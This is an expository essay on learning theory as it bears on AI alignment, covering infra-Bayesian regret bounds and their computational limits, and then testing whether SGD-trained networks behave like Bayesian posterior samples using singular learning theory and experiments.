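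In her last reply, Kosoy sketched how goals might arise inside an ordinary proof. She described an environment with several levels, in which the higher levels change more slowly than the lower ones. A pattern of behaviour at one level serves as a single action at the level above, so a temporary goal is a way of choosing an action one level up. Under some assumptions, an agent should be able to control such an environment without examining every state, and she did not see where the proof would need a lemma about aligned goals. She said she hoped that an agent could also learn such an environment efficiently, as a regret bound would require.

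## Infra-Bayesian bounds and the agents they cover

Nobody has yet proved the bound that Kosoy expects deep learning to satisfy, but she and her collaborators have proved bounds for a different kind of agent, the infra-Bayesian agent. It uses partial models, so it can hold a true hypothesis about a world too complicated for it to describe in full.

### Even digits and odd digits

Suppose a machine prints an endless sequence of binary digits. Before each digit appears, a program can guess 0, guess 1 or pass. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores 0, and passing scores 0.6. The even-numbered digits are always 0. Nothing constrains the odd-numbered digits, which may be random, follow a rule, or be chosen by an opponent who has read the program's code.

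An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability for every digit, including those in odd positions. A partial model is a set of probability distributions, in this case all the distributions under which every digit in an even position is 0. The set is convex, so any weighted average of its members is also a member. Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that we can require convexity without loss of generality, because adding these averages to a set never changes its worst expected reward.

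The agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward, over all the distributions in the set, is highest. On even digits, guessing 0 guarantees a reward of 1. On odd digits, always guessing 0 guarantees nothing, because every odd digit might be 1. Guessing by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, as long as the digit doesn't depend on the toss, and passing guarantees 0.6. The best policy is therefore to guess 0 on even digits and pass on odd ones, which guarantees an average of 0.8 per round.

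Infra-Bayesian regret compares the learner with this guaranteed score. After N rounds, it is 0.8N minus the program's total reward. In general, a partial model M gives each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. Write v(a) for the lowest expected reward of action a over the distributions in M(a). Then

regret after N rounds = N · maxₐ v(a) − expected total reward.

A bound must limit regret whichever model in the class is true and whatever the world does within that model's constraints. The opponent need not exist, and Kosoy treats it mainly as a metaphor for the parts of the world that are too hard to model.

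A Bayesian program can average less than 0.8 per round. Suppose it predicts the even digits correctly but models the odd ones as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. It guesses 0 when its estimate of the chance of a 0 is above 60 percent, and passes when the estimate is between 40 and 60 percent. An opponent prints 0 whenever the program passes and 1 whenever it guesses 0. The share of zeros among the odd digits settles at 60 percent, so the program passes on 60 percent of them and guesses wrongly on the other 40 percent. It averages 0.36 on odd digits and 0.68 overall, and its regret grows by an average of 0.12 per round forever.

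On the other hand, the benchmark can be very low. If all the odd digits happen to be 1, a program that noticed this could earn 1 in every round, yet a program that always passes on odd digits has no regret relative to the partial model. Adding hypotheses to the class can fix this. "Even digits are 0" and "even digits are 0 and odd digits are 1" can both be true of the same world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that an algorithm with low regret on every model in its class will earn at least about as much as the best guarantee that any true model offers. With the second hypothesis in the class, a program needs to learn to guess 1 on odd digits to have low regret.

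### A bandit with an unpredictable symptom

Kosoy's 2024 thesis applies partial models to bandits. In one of her examples, a doctor chooses monthly doses of several drugs for a patient who may have any of three symptoms, A, B and C. Studies have shown how the probability of A depends on the doses, except for one unknown number that varies from patient to patient. They have also shown how the probability of C depends on the doses and on which other symptoms are present, except for some unknown numbers. Symptom B is hard to predict and may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. Each hypothesis therefore fixes the probabilities for A and C and leaves B open.

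If the doctor had only a few treatments to choose from, existing theory would be enough. Algorithms for adversarial bandits limit regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, without assuming anything about how outcomes are generated. That action earns at least as much reward as the partial model guarantees, so these algorithms also have low infra-Bayesian regret. They would also work for the digits if we treated each pair of digits as one round with nine possible actions. But the doctor has infinitely many combinations of doses to choose from. Adversarial theory can handle infinitely many actions only if the reward depends on the action in some regular way, and the unpredictable symptom may prevent that.

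Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of plausible hypotheses. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeats the action that is best under it. If the rewards are as high as guaranteed, the algorithm's regret is small. If not, the average outcome eventually conflicts with some of the hypotheses, and the algorithm discards those and chooses again. The proof shows that it can discard hypotheses only a limited number of times before the remaining ones agree about everything that affects the reward.

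Up to logarithmic factors, the leading term of its regret after N rounds is at most of order

(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N.

Here Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. S is small when the outcomes that satisfy the equations barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, and R depends on how the equations are scaled. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound. When there is a clear gap between the hypotheses, as the thesis defines it, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

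The constants in the thesis's regret bound are large. One of the simplest cases is an ordinary two-dimensional linear bandit, whose actions are the points on a circle and whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. After a million rounds, the bound is about 19 million, but regret cannot exceed 2 million. The bound is therefore vacuous, and it remains so until about 160 million rounds.

The hypotheses must also consist of equations, such as "the probability of symptom A at this dose is 30 percent". But much of what people know takes the form of inequalities, such as "this dose prevents the symptom at least 70 percent of the time". Kosoy proves that for a natural family of inequalities in D dimensions, every learner must have regret of order at least N^((D−3)/(D−1)). This is √N for D = 5, but N^0.9 for D = 21, which is barely better than not learning at all.

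### A theory for any class of partial models

Appel and Kosoy generalize the setting to allow any class of models that assign a convex set of distributions to each action. One round can be a whole episode of many steps, with the policy for the episode as the "action". In their example of a household robot, fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but not of the people around it, who may also react to what it did before. A partial model can leave the people's behaviour open.

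Their algorithm builds on earlier work by Foster and others for ordinary models. In each round, it has an estimate of how the world responds to actions, and it draws its next action at random from a distribution. It chooses the distribution so that any model under which these actions would do badly would also produce observations noticeably different from those the estimate predicts, so the agent either does well or learns something. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret the agent still risks from models within a distance ε of its estimate. Total regret over T rounds is at most 2T times this coefficient, plus terms for the errors of the estimate.

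The estimate comes from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market's prices are the current estimate. If a hypothesis is true and the prices contradict it, its bettor makes money on average. The algorithm sets the prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means that no bettor can go on profiting indefinitely and the prices can't go on contradicting a true hypothesis. With probability 1 − δ, the total error is at most ln(2n/δ) for n hypotheses. For 1,024 hypotheses and δ = 1 percent, this is 12.2, against 6.93 for the ordinary mixture bound. (The two figures measure error differently, but both grow with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.)

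The coefficient also helps show which classes an agent can learn. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and a good enough estimator exists, the algorithm's regret grows as T^p for some p below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this.

Appel and Kosoy work out two special cases. For the linear bandits of the thesis, they reduce the factor Z² to Z. The other case is an environment with S states and A actions, run in episodes of H steps, where the next state comes from a convex set of distributions that can involve inequalities. Regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), again up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms and put rewards on the same scale, the new bound is lower only when T is greater than S⁷A, which is about 560,000 episodes for six states and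 two actions.

For this second case, earlier work had found environments in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. That result does not apply to regret against the guaranteed score, because that score is easier to match.

### What the agents have to compute

A regret bound limits how many rounds an agent needs, but not how much it must compute between rounds. Kosoy's thesis does not analyze the amount of computation required, and neither do Appel and Kosoy. Their algorithm for episodes may need far more computation than anyone could supply.

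Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first efficient algorithm for a case of this kind. The hypotheses are linear equations, as in the thesis, and both the actions and the outcomes form Euclidean balls. The algorithm summarizes what it has learned as an ellipsoid, which contains the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. It plays the action whose worst outcome is best, with a penalty on outcomes that lie far outside the ellipsoid. When the outcomes it observes stray too far, it enlarges the ellipsoid, which it needs to do only about log T times. Its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. (Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of order T^(2/3), and report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.)

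Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. A simplex is the natural choice when the outcome is which of three symptoms a patient has. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't quickly work out which action has the best guarantee. They also construct a case in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

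*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without actions. The learner may name several possible labels, and succeeds if one of them is correct and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. For every class of hypotheses, the best possible bound on mistakes over N rounds is constant, of order √N, or of order N, up to logarithmic factors. In the last case, the learner may keep making mistakes at a nearly constant rate.

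In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a two-armed bandit whose arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of paying −1,000. Unlike a Bayesian agent, the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the world being safe or risky.

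| Worlds in the test | Bayesian agent's prior that the world is risky | Median regret, Bayesian (greedy) | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% risky | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it was so cautious that it lost nearly the maximum possible of 40. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time and that their agent handles only small problems without states or neural networks.

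### Why the theorems do not reach trained networks

None of these papers contains a theorem about a network trained by SGD. Their upper bounds apply to specific algorithms that keep an explicit record of which hypotheses remain plausible and compute each action from it, which SGD does not do. A network trained by SGD might still satisfy a similar bound, but that would need a separate proof.

The negative results apply more widely. Kosoy's lower bounds hold for every learner, so a neural network can't do better than they allow. The hardness results hold for every learner that runs in polynomial time, including a network if its training also takes polynomial time. But both kinds of result concern the hardest problems in each class, and a network may do well on the problems people give it.

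Ordinary training may also not produce infra-Bayesian behaviour. Suppose engineers train a network to predict the machine's digits, and 90 percent of the odd digits in the training data happen to be 1. The network minimizes its log loss by giving 1 a probability of 90 percent on odd digits. An agent that acts on this forecast will guess 1, because the expected reward of 0.9 is higher than the 0.6 for passing. If the odd digits are all 0 after deployment and the network doesn't adapt, the agent averages 0.5 per round and its regret grows by 0.3 per round. Minimizing log loss did not train the network to leave the probabilities of the odd digits unspecified. Engineers could train the agent against an opponent who chooses the odd digits, but a bound for that agent would also need its own proof.

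### An assumption about the data

Even if these theorems don't cover networks, partial models might help explain why networks succeed. Two alignment researchers, Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, discussed this possibility online. Shah's main complaint about theories of deep learning was that they didn't try to explain why networks large enough to memorize their training data learn programs that generalize instead. He thought an explanation would have to assume something about the real world, and that theorists seemed reluctant to do this.

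The complaint goes back to a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. One network trained with the correct labels classified all the training photographs correctly, along with more than 85 percent of new ones. The researchers then gave each training photograph a random label and trained the same kind of network again. It still learned every training label, but it classified about 10 percent of new photographs correctly, the same as guessing.

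A theorem that refers only to the network's design and training procedure covers both runs. It must therefore allow for a network that is perfect on its training data and no better than chance on new data, so it can't explain why the first run went well. The two runs differed only in their data, so an explanation has to include some fact about the data.

Shah saw no interesting assumption of this kind in infra-Bayesian theory. Demski replied that the theory is largely about which assumptions are realistic. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian reasoning over all computable hypotheses, assumes that some program describes the whole world. Infra-Bayesianism assumes only that useful partial models exist, which is a weaker assumption but could still be false.

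Shah asked how it could be false, since a partial model that leaves enough open is true of any world. He granted that some worlds might have no useful partial model, but he knew of no technical result that depended on the model being useful. In the digits example, "any digit can be anything" is a true partial model of every possible machine, and it guarantees 0.6 per round to a program that always passes.

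Demski gave two answers. The first was that in our world, simple low-level rules often give rise to simple behaviour at larger scales, so we can make predictions without modelling every low-level detail. A cook, for example, can predict when water will boil without tracking its molecules. He admitted that a world where nobody could predict anything without that detail might be logically impossible, at least if it contained computers.

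His second answer was that the regret bounds already measure usefulness. If an agent would earn a substantial reward by believing some true partial model, the bound implies that it will eventually earn at least that much. For the machine that prints digits, the empty model guarantees a reward of 0.6 and the model about even digits guarantees 0.8, so the second model's usefulness is the difference of 0.2.

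This convinced Shah that it was reasonable to assume that some partial model describes the real world well enough to give a non-vacuous regret bound. He agreed that the existing work might eventually help, but didn't think it had made much progress towards claims about real systems. Later papers give better bounds and one efficient algorithm, but they do not identify a partial model of any real data set or calculate what it would guarantee.

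### Regularities that exist and regularities that SGD finds

Demski's assumption is about the world, but a theory of deep learning also needs to explain why SGD finds the patterns the world contains. A program could store each of Zhang's correctly labelled training photographs with its label and guess at random on new ones. It would make no errors on the training data but would be right only about 10 percent of the time on new photographs. This program fails with the same data the network had, so the regularities in the data can't be the whole explanation for the network's success.

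A useful partial model can also exist even if no practical learner can exploit it. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results cover problems where the true hypothesis is in the class and offers a guarantee, but no fast algorithm can reliably come close to that guarantee. A bound for deep learning would therefore need the premises that the environment has a useful partial model and that gradient training finds models of that kind.

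Demski didn't think alignment research had to wait for the second premise. He complained that the guarantees of older learning theory were of little use in arguing that a system is safe. He would be satisfied with a guarantee that holds, under plausible assumptions about the world, for some system researchers can describe, even one less capable than a neural network. This is a reasonable goal for a theory of safe agents, but it leaves open whether the agents companies deploy have any such guarantee.

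He guessed that a large network with random initial weights acts as a mixture of very many models, and that training suppresses the ones that fit the data badly. The result would be a fair approximation to a Bayesian posterior, and he would expect it to generalize for that reason. Shah didn't share the intuition, and neither of them thought their disagreement depended on it. But the guess matters a great deal for a bound on the training-time learner, and researchers can test it by comparing the networks that SGD produces with samples from a posterior.

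## Whether gradient descent samples from a Bayesian posterior

Demski's guess that training turns a large random network into something close to a posterior could mean at least three things. We can see how they differ in a network with only two weights, u and w, that predicts y from x by the formula y = u·w·x. The weights (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) give the same function, because u·w is 4 in both.

The weight claim is that SGD ends at each setting of the weights as often as a random draw from the posterior would, where the prior is the distribution of the initial weights. The function claim is that SGD finds each function with its posterior probability. SGD could then end at (2, 2) far more often than at (8, 0.5), since both settings compute 4x and only their total frequency matters. The simplicity claim is only that SGD and the posterior both favour simple functions, though they may give a particular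 function very different probabilities.

A regret bound needs only the function claim, because a network's loss depends on its predictions and not on how its weights produce them. The match can also be approximate. If SGD finds each function at most c times as often as the posterior does, its expected loss is at most c times that of a random draw from the posterior, because loss is never negative. For example, if such a draw misclassifies 1.6 percent of images on average and c is 10, SGD misclassifies at most 16 percent on average. But the condition has to hold for every function, and a single bad function that SGD finds often and the posterior almost never produces can make c enormous. The simplicity claim doesn't limit c, so it doesn't imply a bound.

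### How noise turns descent into sampling

The argument for the weight claim comes from physics. Gradient descent without noise moves to a minimum and stops. If we add random noise to every step, the weights keep moving, and they spend more time where the loss is low. Paul Langevin described particles in a liquid this way, and statisticians use the same equation to draw samples from a posterior. Let U(θ) be the total log loss of the weight θ on the training data, minus the logarithm of its prior probability. The update is

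θ_new = θ − η·U′(θ) + √(2η)·z,

where η is the learning rate (the size of the steps), U′ is the slope of U, and z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. If η is small and the process runs long enough, the share of time it spends near θ becomes proportional to e^(−U(θ)). That is the prior times the likelihood, so the process is sampling from the posterior.

We can check this when U(θ) = aθ²/2, for which the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/a. Each step multiplies θ by (1 − ηa) and adds noise with variance 2η. Once the variance V of θ stops changing, V = (1 − ηa)²V + 2η, which gives V = 1/(a(1 − ηa/2)). As η shrinks, V approaches the posterior variance, 1/a.

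Statisticians who want to sample from a posterior add this noise on purpose, in a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *MCMC* (2025) contrasts it with SGD, which is used to find a single point of low loss. But SGD also has noise, because each batch of data gives a slightly different gradient. The weight claim depends on batch noise having the same effect as Langevin noise.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can sample from a Bayesian posterior in one dimension. If a program estimates the average of 10,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat, the posterior variance is 1/10,000. If the program runs SGD on half the squared error with batches of 32, the variance of its estimate settles at η/(32(2 − η)), where η is the learning rate. This matches the posterior variance when η is about 0.0064, but is 16 times too large when η is 0.1. The variance depends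 on the learning rate and batch size, which people don't ordinarily choose to match the posterior.

With more than one weight, there may be no step size at which SGD matches the posterior. In a linear model with two inputs, if the second input is ten times as large as the first, the loss has 100 times the curvature along the second input's weight, so the posterior variance of that weight is 100 times smaller. However, the batch noise in that direction has 100 times the variance, which cancels the effect of the curvature, so SGD spreads about equally far along both weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) makes the same point about SGD at small scales, that it does not follow the posterior inside a low-loss region whose curvature depends on the direction.

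### Weights that SGD always balances

A more drastic failure occurs in networks where different weights compute the same function. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study models like the one with weights u and w, where we can double u and halve w without changing any prediction. A step of SGD changes u to u − ηgw and w to w − ηgu, where g depends on the batch. If we square both and subtract, we find that

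u² − w² becomes (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²).

If the steps are small, each one brings the two weights closer to equal size. Without batch noise, this stops at the minimum, where g is zero. Batch noise keeps g fluctuating, so u² − w² goes to zero. A network that starts at (8, 0.5) therefore drifts towards equal weights even if its predictions hardly change. Langevin noise has the opposite effect because it pushes the weights in every direction, including along the curve on which u·w stays the same.

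SGD thus ends on the lines where u and w have the same size. These lines have no area, so the posterior gives them zero probability. The KL divergence between SGD's distribution and the posterior, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is therefore infinite. Ziyin and colleagues point out that any network with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, has this symmetry, and that it often appears in the attention layers of transformers. They conclude that SGD may be fundamentally inappropriate for approximating the posterior of a model with such symmetries.

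For these models, the weight claim is false. The function claim could still be true, because an algorithm that always chose (2, 2) over (8, 0.5) could find each function with exactly the probability the posterior gives it. The divergence between the weight distributions can therefore be infinite even when there is none between the predictions.

Ziyin and colleagues also calculate how often SGD finds each value of u·w, which does bear on the function claim. If the learning rate divided by the batch size is above a critical value, both weights collapse to zero. Suppose the true relation is y = x plus noise, and both x and the noise have variance 1. By their formula, the critical value is then 1/3. Above it, the network predicts zero for every input however much data it is trained on, whereas the posterior concentrates on the correct value of 1. With batches of 32, though, the learning rate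 would have to be above 10, about a thousand times a common default. Ziyin and colleagues say that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only at a small learning rate, and acknowledge that their theory covers only a minimal model.

Sampling a deep network's posterior would also take unrealistically long, even with the Langevin method, according to Scherlis and Belrose. They call the strong Bayesian claim "likely false" for real networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that researchers should sample only the neighbourhood of one trained solution, because the full posterior is so complicated.

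A weaker version of the weight claim may hold within such a neighbourhood. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, with some places hard to reach. They find that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than they would under Bayes' rule, with a correction for which weights SGD can reach. They report supporting experiments on several models and data sets. But their result only describes how SGD moves within a region after arriving there. It doesn't establish which region SGD reaches, and most of a network's behaviour depends on that.

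### A million trained networks

In the classic test of the function claim, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained up to a million copies of the same network and counted how often each function appeared. In their main experiment, the network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each copy started from new random weights and trained on the same 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. They recorded each copy's answers on 100 new images and treated two copies as the same function if all 100 answers matched, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

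Finding the posterior directly would have meant drawing random weights until some fit all 10,000 training images, which would have taken far too long. The paper instead uses a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider. Its posterior has an exact formula when the loss is the squared error, so the paper also draws a million samples from it.

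The two sets of results were very similar. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability in each, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 percent of SGD's probability and 99.96 percent of the posterior's. Networks trained by SGD misclassified an average of 1.88 percent of the new images, compared with 1.61 percent for the Bayesian samples.

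Mingard and colleagues found similar but often looser agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small network on radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. The agreement also held for four common variants of SGD. They concluded that the networks' tendency to generalize comes mainly from the prior, and that SGD adds smaller corrections.

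They explain the agreement by the enormous differences in how much of weight space each function takes up. If one function takes up a billion times as much space as another, a search procedure will probably find it first, even if the procedure is only roughly fair. If so, agreement should get worse when the differences are smaller, and they tested this by giving random labels to 20 percent of the training images. The trained networks then misclassified 13.4 percent of new images on average, while the Bayesian samples misclassified 5.8 percent. The functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3 percent of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3 percent of the optimizer's.

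About three quarters of the time, training produced a function that did not appear in the Bayesian sample. The factor c, which was around ten for the common functions on clean data, may have no useful limit here. Real training data usually contain errors, so a bound that held only for perfectly labelled data would apply to few deployed systems.

Optimizer settings also affect the error of the trained network, though the posterior doesn't depend on them. When the researchers trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and raised the batch size from 32 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. They call such effects second-order, which is fair for explaining why networks generalize at all, but a factor of more than two is large for a bound on the number of mistakes.

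The posterior in these experiments is an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The counting method also does not extend to large test sets, because the number of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of test images. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks needed, so if 100 images take a million training runs, 200 would take about a trillion.

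### The volume of a language model

Researchers who work with larger networks therefore measure something easier. Scherlis and Belrose estimate how much of weight space behaves almost exactly like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a chance of one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random initial weights would give predictions within 0.01 nats of the trained model's.

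Although this number is tiny, the mixture bound depends only on its logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10 to the power of 360 million is about 829 million, so a Bayesian mixture over random networks of this design would lose at most about 829 million nats more than networks in Pythia's neighbourhood. Over 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models predict), that is about 0.008 nats per token. The true figure may be even lower, because the method tends to underestimate volume. The bound is therefore small enough to be useful, and it would apply to SGD if SGD behaved like this mixture.

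Nobody can compute the mixture, so the guarantee would apply to real networks only if the function claim held. Scherlis and Belrose propose a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, in which the probability that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of the region's surroundings, regardless of how training behaves within the region. In support, they find that overfitted networks that generalize badly occupy smaller volumes than networks that generalize well. A direct test would also have to measure how often training reaches each region, as Mingard and colleagues did for small networks.

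The hypothesis may also fit some optimizers better than others. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam and similar methods partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from occupying more volume in weight space, which would explain why these methods often generalize worse than plain SGD. If so, a bound based on volume would need a correction for the optimizer.

### Loss against complexity

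Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the posterior of a network changes as data accumulate. Consider a region of weight space whose best weights have an average loss of L per example. After n examples, weights that are worse than the best by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the posterior. Each of the others contributes about e^(−nL). The theory shows that the volume of weights within a small distance c of the lowest loss usually shrinks like c^λ, for some number λ. With c = 1/n, the region's total is about e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

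F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

and the posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy.

The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity. If a model has d weights and the loss curves upwards in every direction, the good weights form a small ellipsoid whose volume shrinks in proportion to c^(d/2), so λ = d/2. A network's weights can usually move in many directions without changing the loss, so its λ is lower than d/2.

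Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 lower per example than another's, but its λ is higher by 5. This more complex region has the greater posterior probability once 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, which happens at about 4,200 examples. At 1,000 examples, the simpler region is about 45 billion times as probable as the complex one. At 10,000, the complex region is more than 10²³ times as probable as the simpler one. The posterior therefore moves quite suddenly from one kind of solution to another as the number of examples grows.

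The free energy of the whole network is also the total log loss of the Bayesian mixture, written −ln ξ(x) in the clinic example. So λ ln n is the mixture's regret relative to the best weights. With the clinic's 1,024 hypotheses, regret was bounded by a constant. For a network with continuous weights, it grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, at a rate set by λ. In this sense, singular learning theory already contains a regret estimate for deep networks, but the estimate is for the Bayesian mixture.

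Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for signs of the same process in SGD. Their network receives six numbers, only one of them nonzero, compresses them into two, and tries to reconstruct all six. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and good solutions arrange the arrows into regular polygons. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The formula predicts that the posterior will favour pentagons with few examples and hexagons with many. The researchers found this change when they sampled from the posterior.

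They then trained the network with SGD. The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. Chen and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each drop. According to Carroll, who worked on a 2024 follow-up, transformers also acquire in-context learning in distinct stages, which researchers can detect from the geometry of the loss.

This is good evidence for the simplicity claim in the toy model, but weaker evidence for the function claim. The Bayesian transition happens as the number of examples grows, while the SGD transition happens as training continues, so the two could follow the same order for different reasons. Gradient descent can move from simple to complex solutions without sampling from a posterior. If both weights in the two-weight network start very small, they at first grow exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly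 x and y are correlated. In a network with several such pairs of weights, a pair fitting a correlation twice as strong reaches a given size in half the time, so the network learns the strongest correlations first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes this as a consistent finding for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units.

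### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, and that it explains less than its supporters in the alignment community suggested. His example is a learner that fits polynomials of degree four using 15 parameters, arranged so that an intuitively complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simple one. The learner satisfies all the theory's assumptions, but on a small data set it will tend to choose the complicated polynomial.

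The example shows that λ measures a function's complexity relative to how a model represents it, so the same function can have a low λ in one architecture and a high λ in another. To predict that networks will do well on real problems, we also need to know that their architecture gives the right functions a low λ. Skalse prefers to study the map from weights to functions directly, as the 2020 experiments did.

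In the discussion under *My criticism of singular learning theory*, one supporter of the theory accepted much of this. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalize at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the charge that the theory ignores how weights map to functions, since λ depends on that map as well as on the prior and the true distribution. He added that the theory does include a result about generalization, which is that a Bayesian learner's expected error per example approaches λ/n, the rate at which λ ln n grows. He agreed that people usually train networks with SGD and care about other quantities.

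Several participants considered the polynomial example pathological, and Skalse agreed. He still expects a low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but says this needs assumptions the theory does not supply. This gap is serious for a regret bound because λ ln n limits regret only relative to the best weights, and a bound with a large λ may take a very long time to become useful.

The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with realistic amounts of data, the error could be exponentially large in the number of weights. The supporter who answered Skalse said that experiments must settle whether the formula works with finite data, and that it had done surprisingly well in the toy model of Chen and colleagues. It is not yet known whether it works for large language models.

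### The case that training is a different kind of process

The prosaic view in alignment research is that work should start from how current deep learning behaves rather than from ideal agents. Its supporters can accept that small classifiers look Bayesian and still have at least four reasons to doubt that the comparison extends to the systems that matter.

The order of the training examples affects what SGD learns, but it doesn't affect a Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by one factor for each independent example. For instance, if a program uses SGD to average measurements, with one measurement per step and a learning rate of 0.01, the latest measurement counts about 23,000 times as much as one from 1,000 steps earlier. Repeated passes over shuffled data reduce this effect, but an agent that learns from a changing stream of tasks may not be trained that way.

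Where SGD ends also depends on where it starts. In the model that Ziyin and colleagues solved, weights that all start at zero stay there, because every gradient is zero. Simon and colleagues show that the scale of a network's output matters too, using a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate one with three. When they multiply the network's output by 0.1, its weights move a long way and line up with the three target neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. A Bayesian could treat the output scale as part of the prior, because it changes which functions random weights produce. The order of the data and the length of training are harder to treat as part of the prior.

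The same experiment illustrates feature learning. Researchers call training "lazy" when the network's internal features hardly change, and "rich" when they adapt to the data. Lazy networks are much easier to analyze, but theories based on them often overestimate how much data a network needs. In problems where only a few directions in the data matter, rich networks provably need fewer examples because they learn those directions. The Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used as their posterior is lazy in this sense, since its features are fixed in advance. Good agreement with it on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence about language models, which depend heavily on learned features. Feature learning is still compatible with Bayesian inference, because the posterior of a finite-width network also adapts its features, but that posterior is much harder to calculate.

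Reinforcement learning is even further from Langevin dynamics. In the digit experiments, the training set is fixed, and the loss measures how well the network predicts it. When an agent learns from rewards, changes to its weights also change its data, and its objective is expected reward, which isn't the logarithm of a likelihood. So e^(−U) is not a posterior, even if the noise is exactly what Langevin dynamics requires.

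Suppose the clinic whose treatments A and B cure 80 and 40 percent of patients now uses a program that chooses A with probability p. A single weight controls p, and a policy gradient method adjusts the weight. The expected gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference in cure rates, which is 0.1 at p = 0.5. If early bad luck with A has brought p down to 0.001, the gradient is about 0.0004, so the program learns 250 times more slowly just when p most needs to rise. A Bayesian program could have the same bad luck, but it would keep a record of how few patients had tried A, and posterior sampling would try A again because of that uncertainty. The policy gradient program stores only p, which could be low because A did badly in many trials or because it did badly in a few early ones.

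### A mechanics of learning

The prosaic view also has a constructive research programme. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging and will resemble physics. The theory would describe how training unfolds, predict overall quantities such as the test loss, and be tested by experiment. They prioritise accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

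They can point to some successes. For lazy networks, theorists can predict the average test error on a given problem from the architecture and the data. Theorists have also worked out how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider, so engineers can tune a small network and use the same setting for a large one. Different architectures trained on the same images often learn nearly the same function, which suggests that there may be a fairly simple description of what networks learn. This observation fits Kosoy's view as well as theirs. They also agree with her that no learner can succeed on arbitrary data, and that deep learning's success must depend on something that natural data sets have in common.

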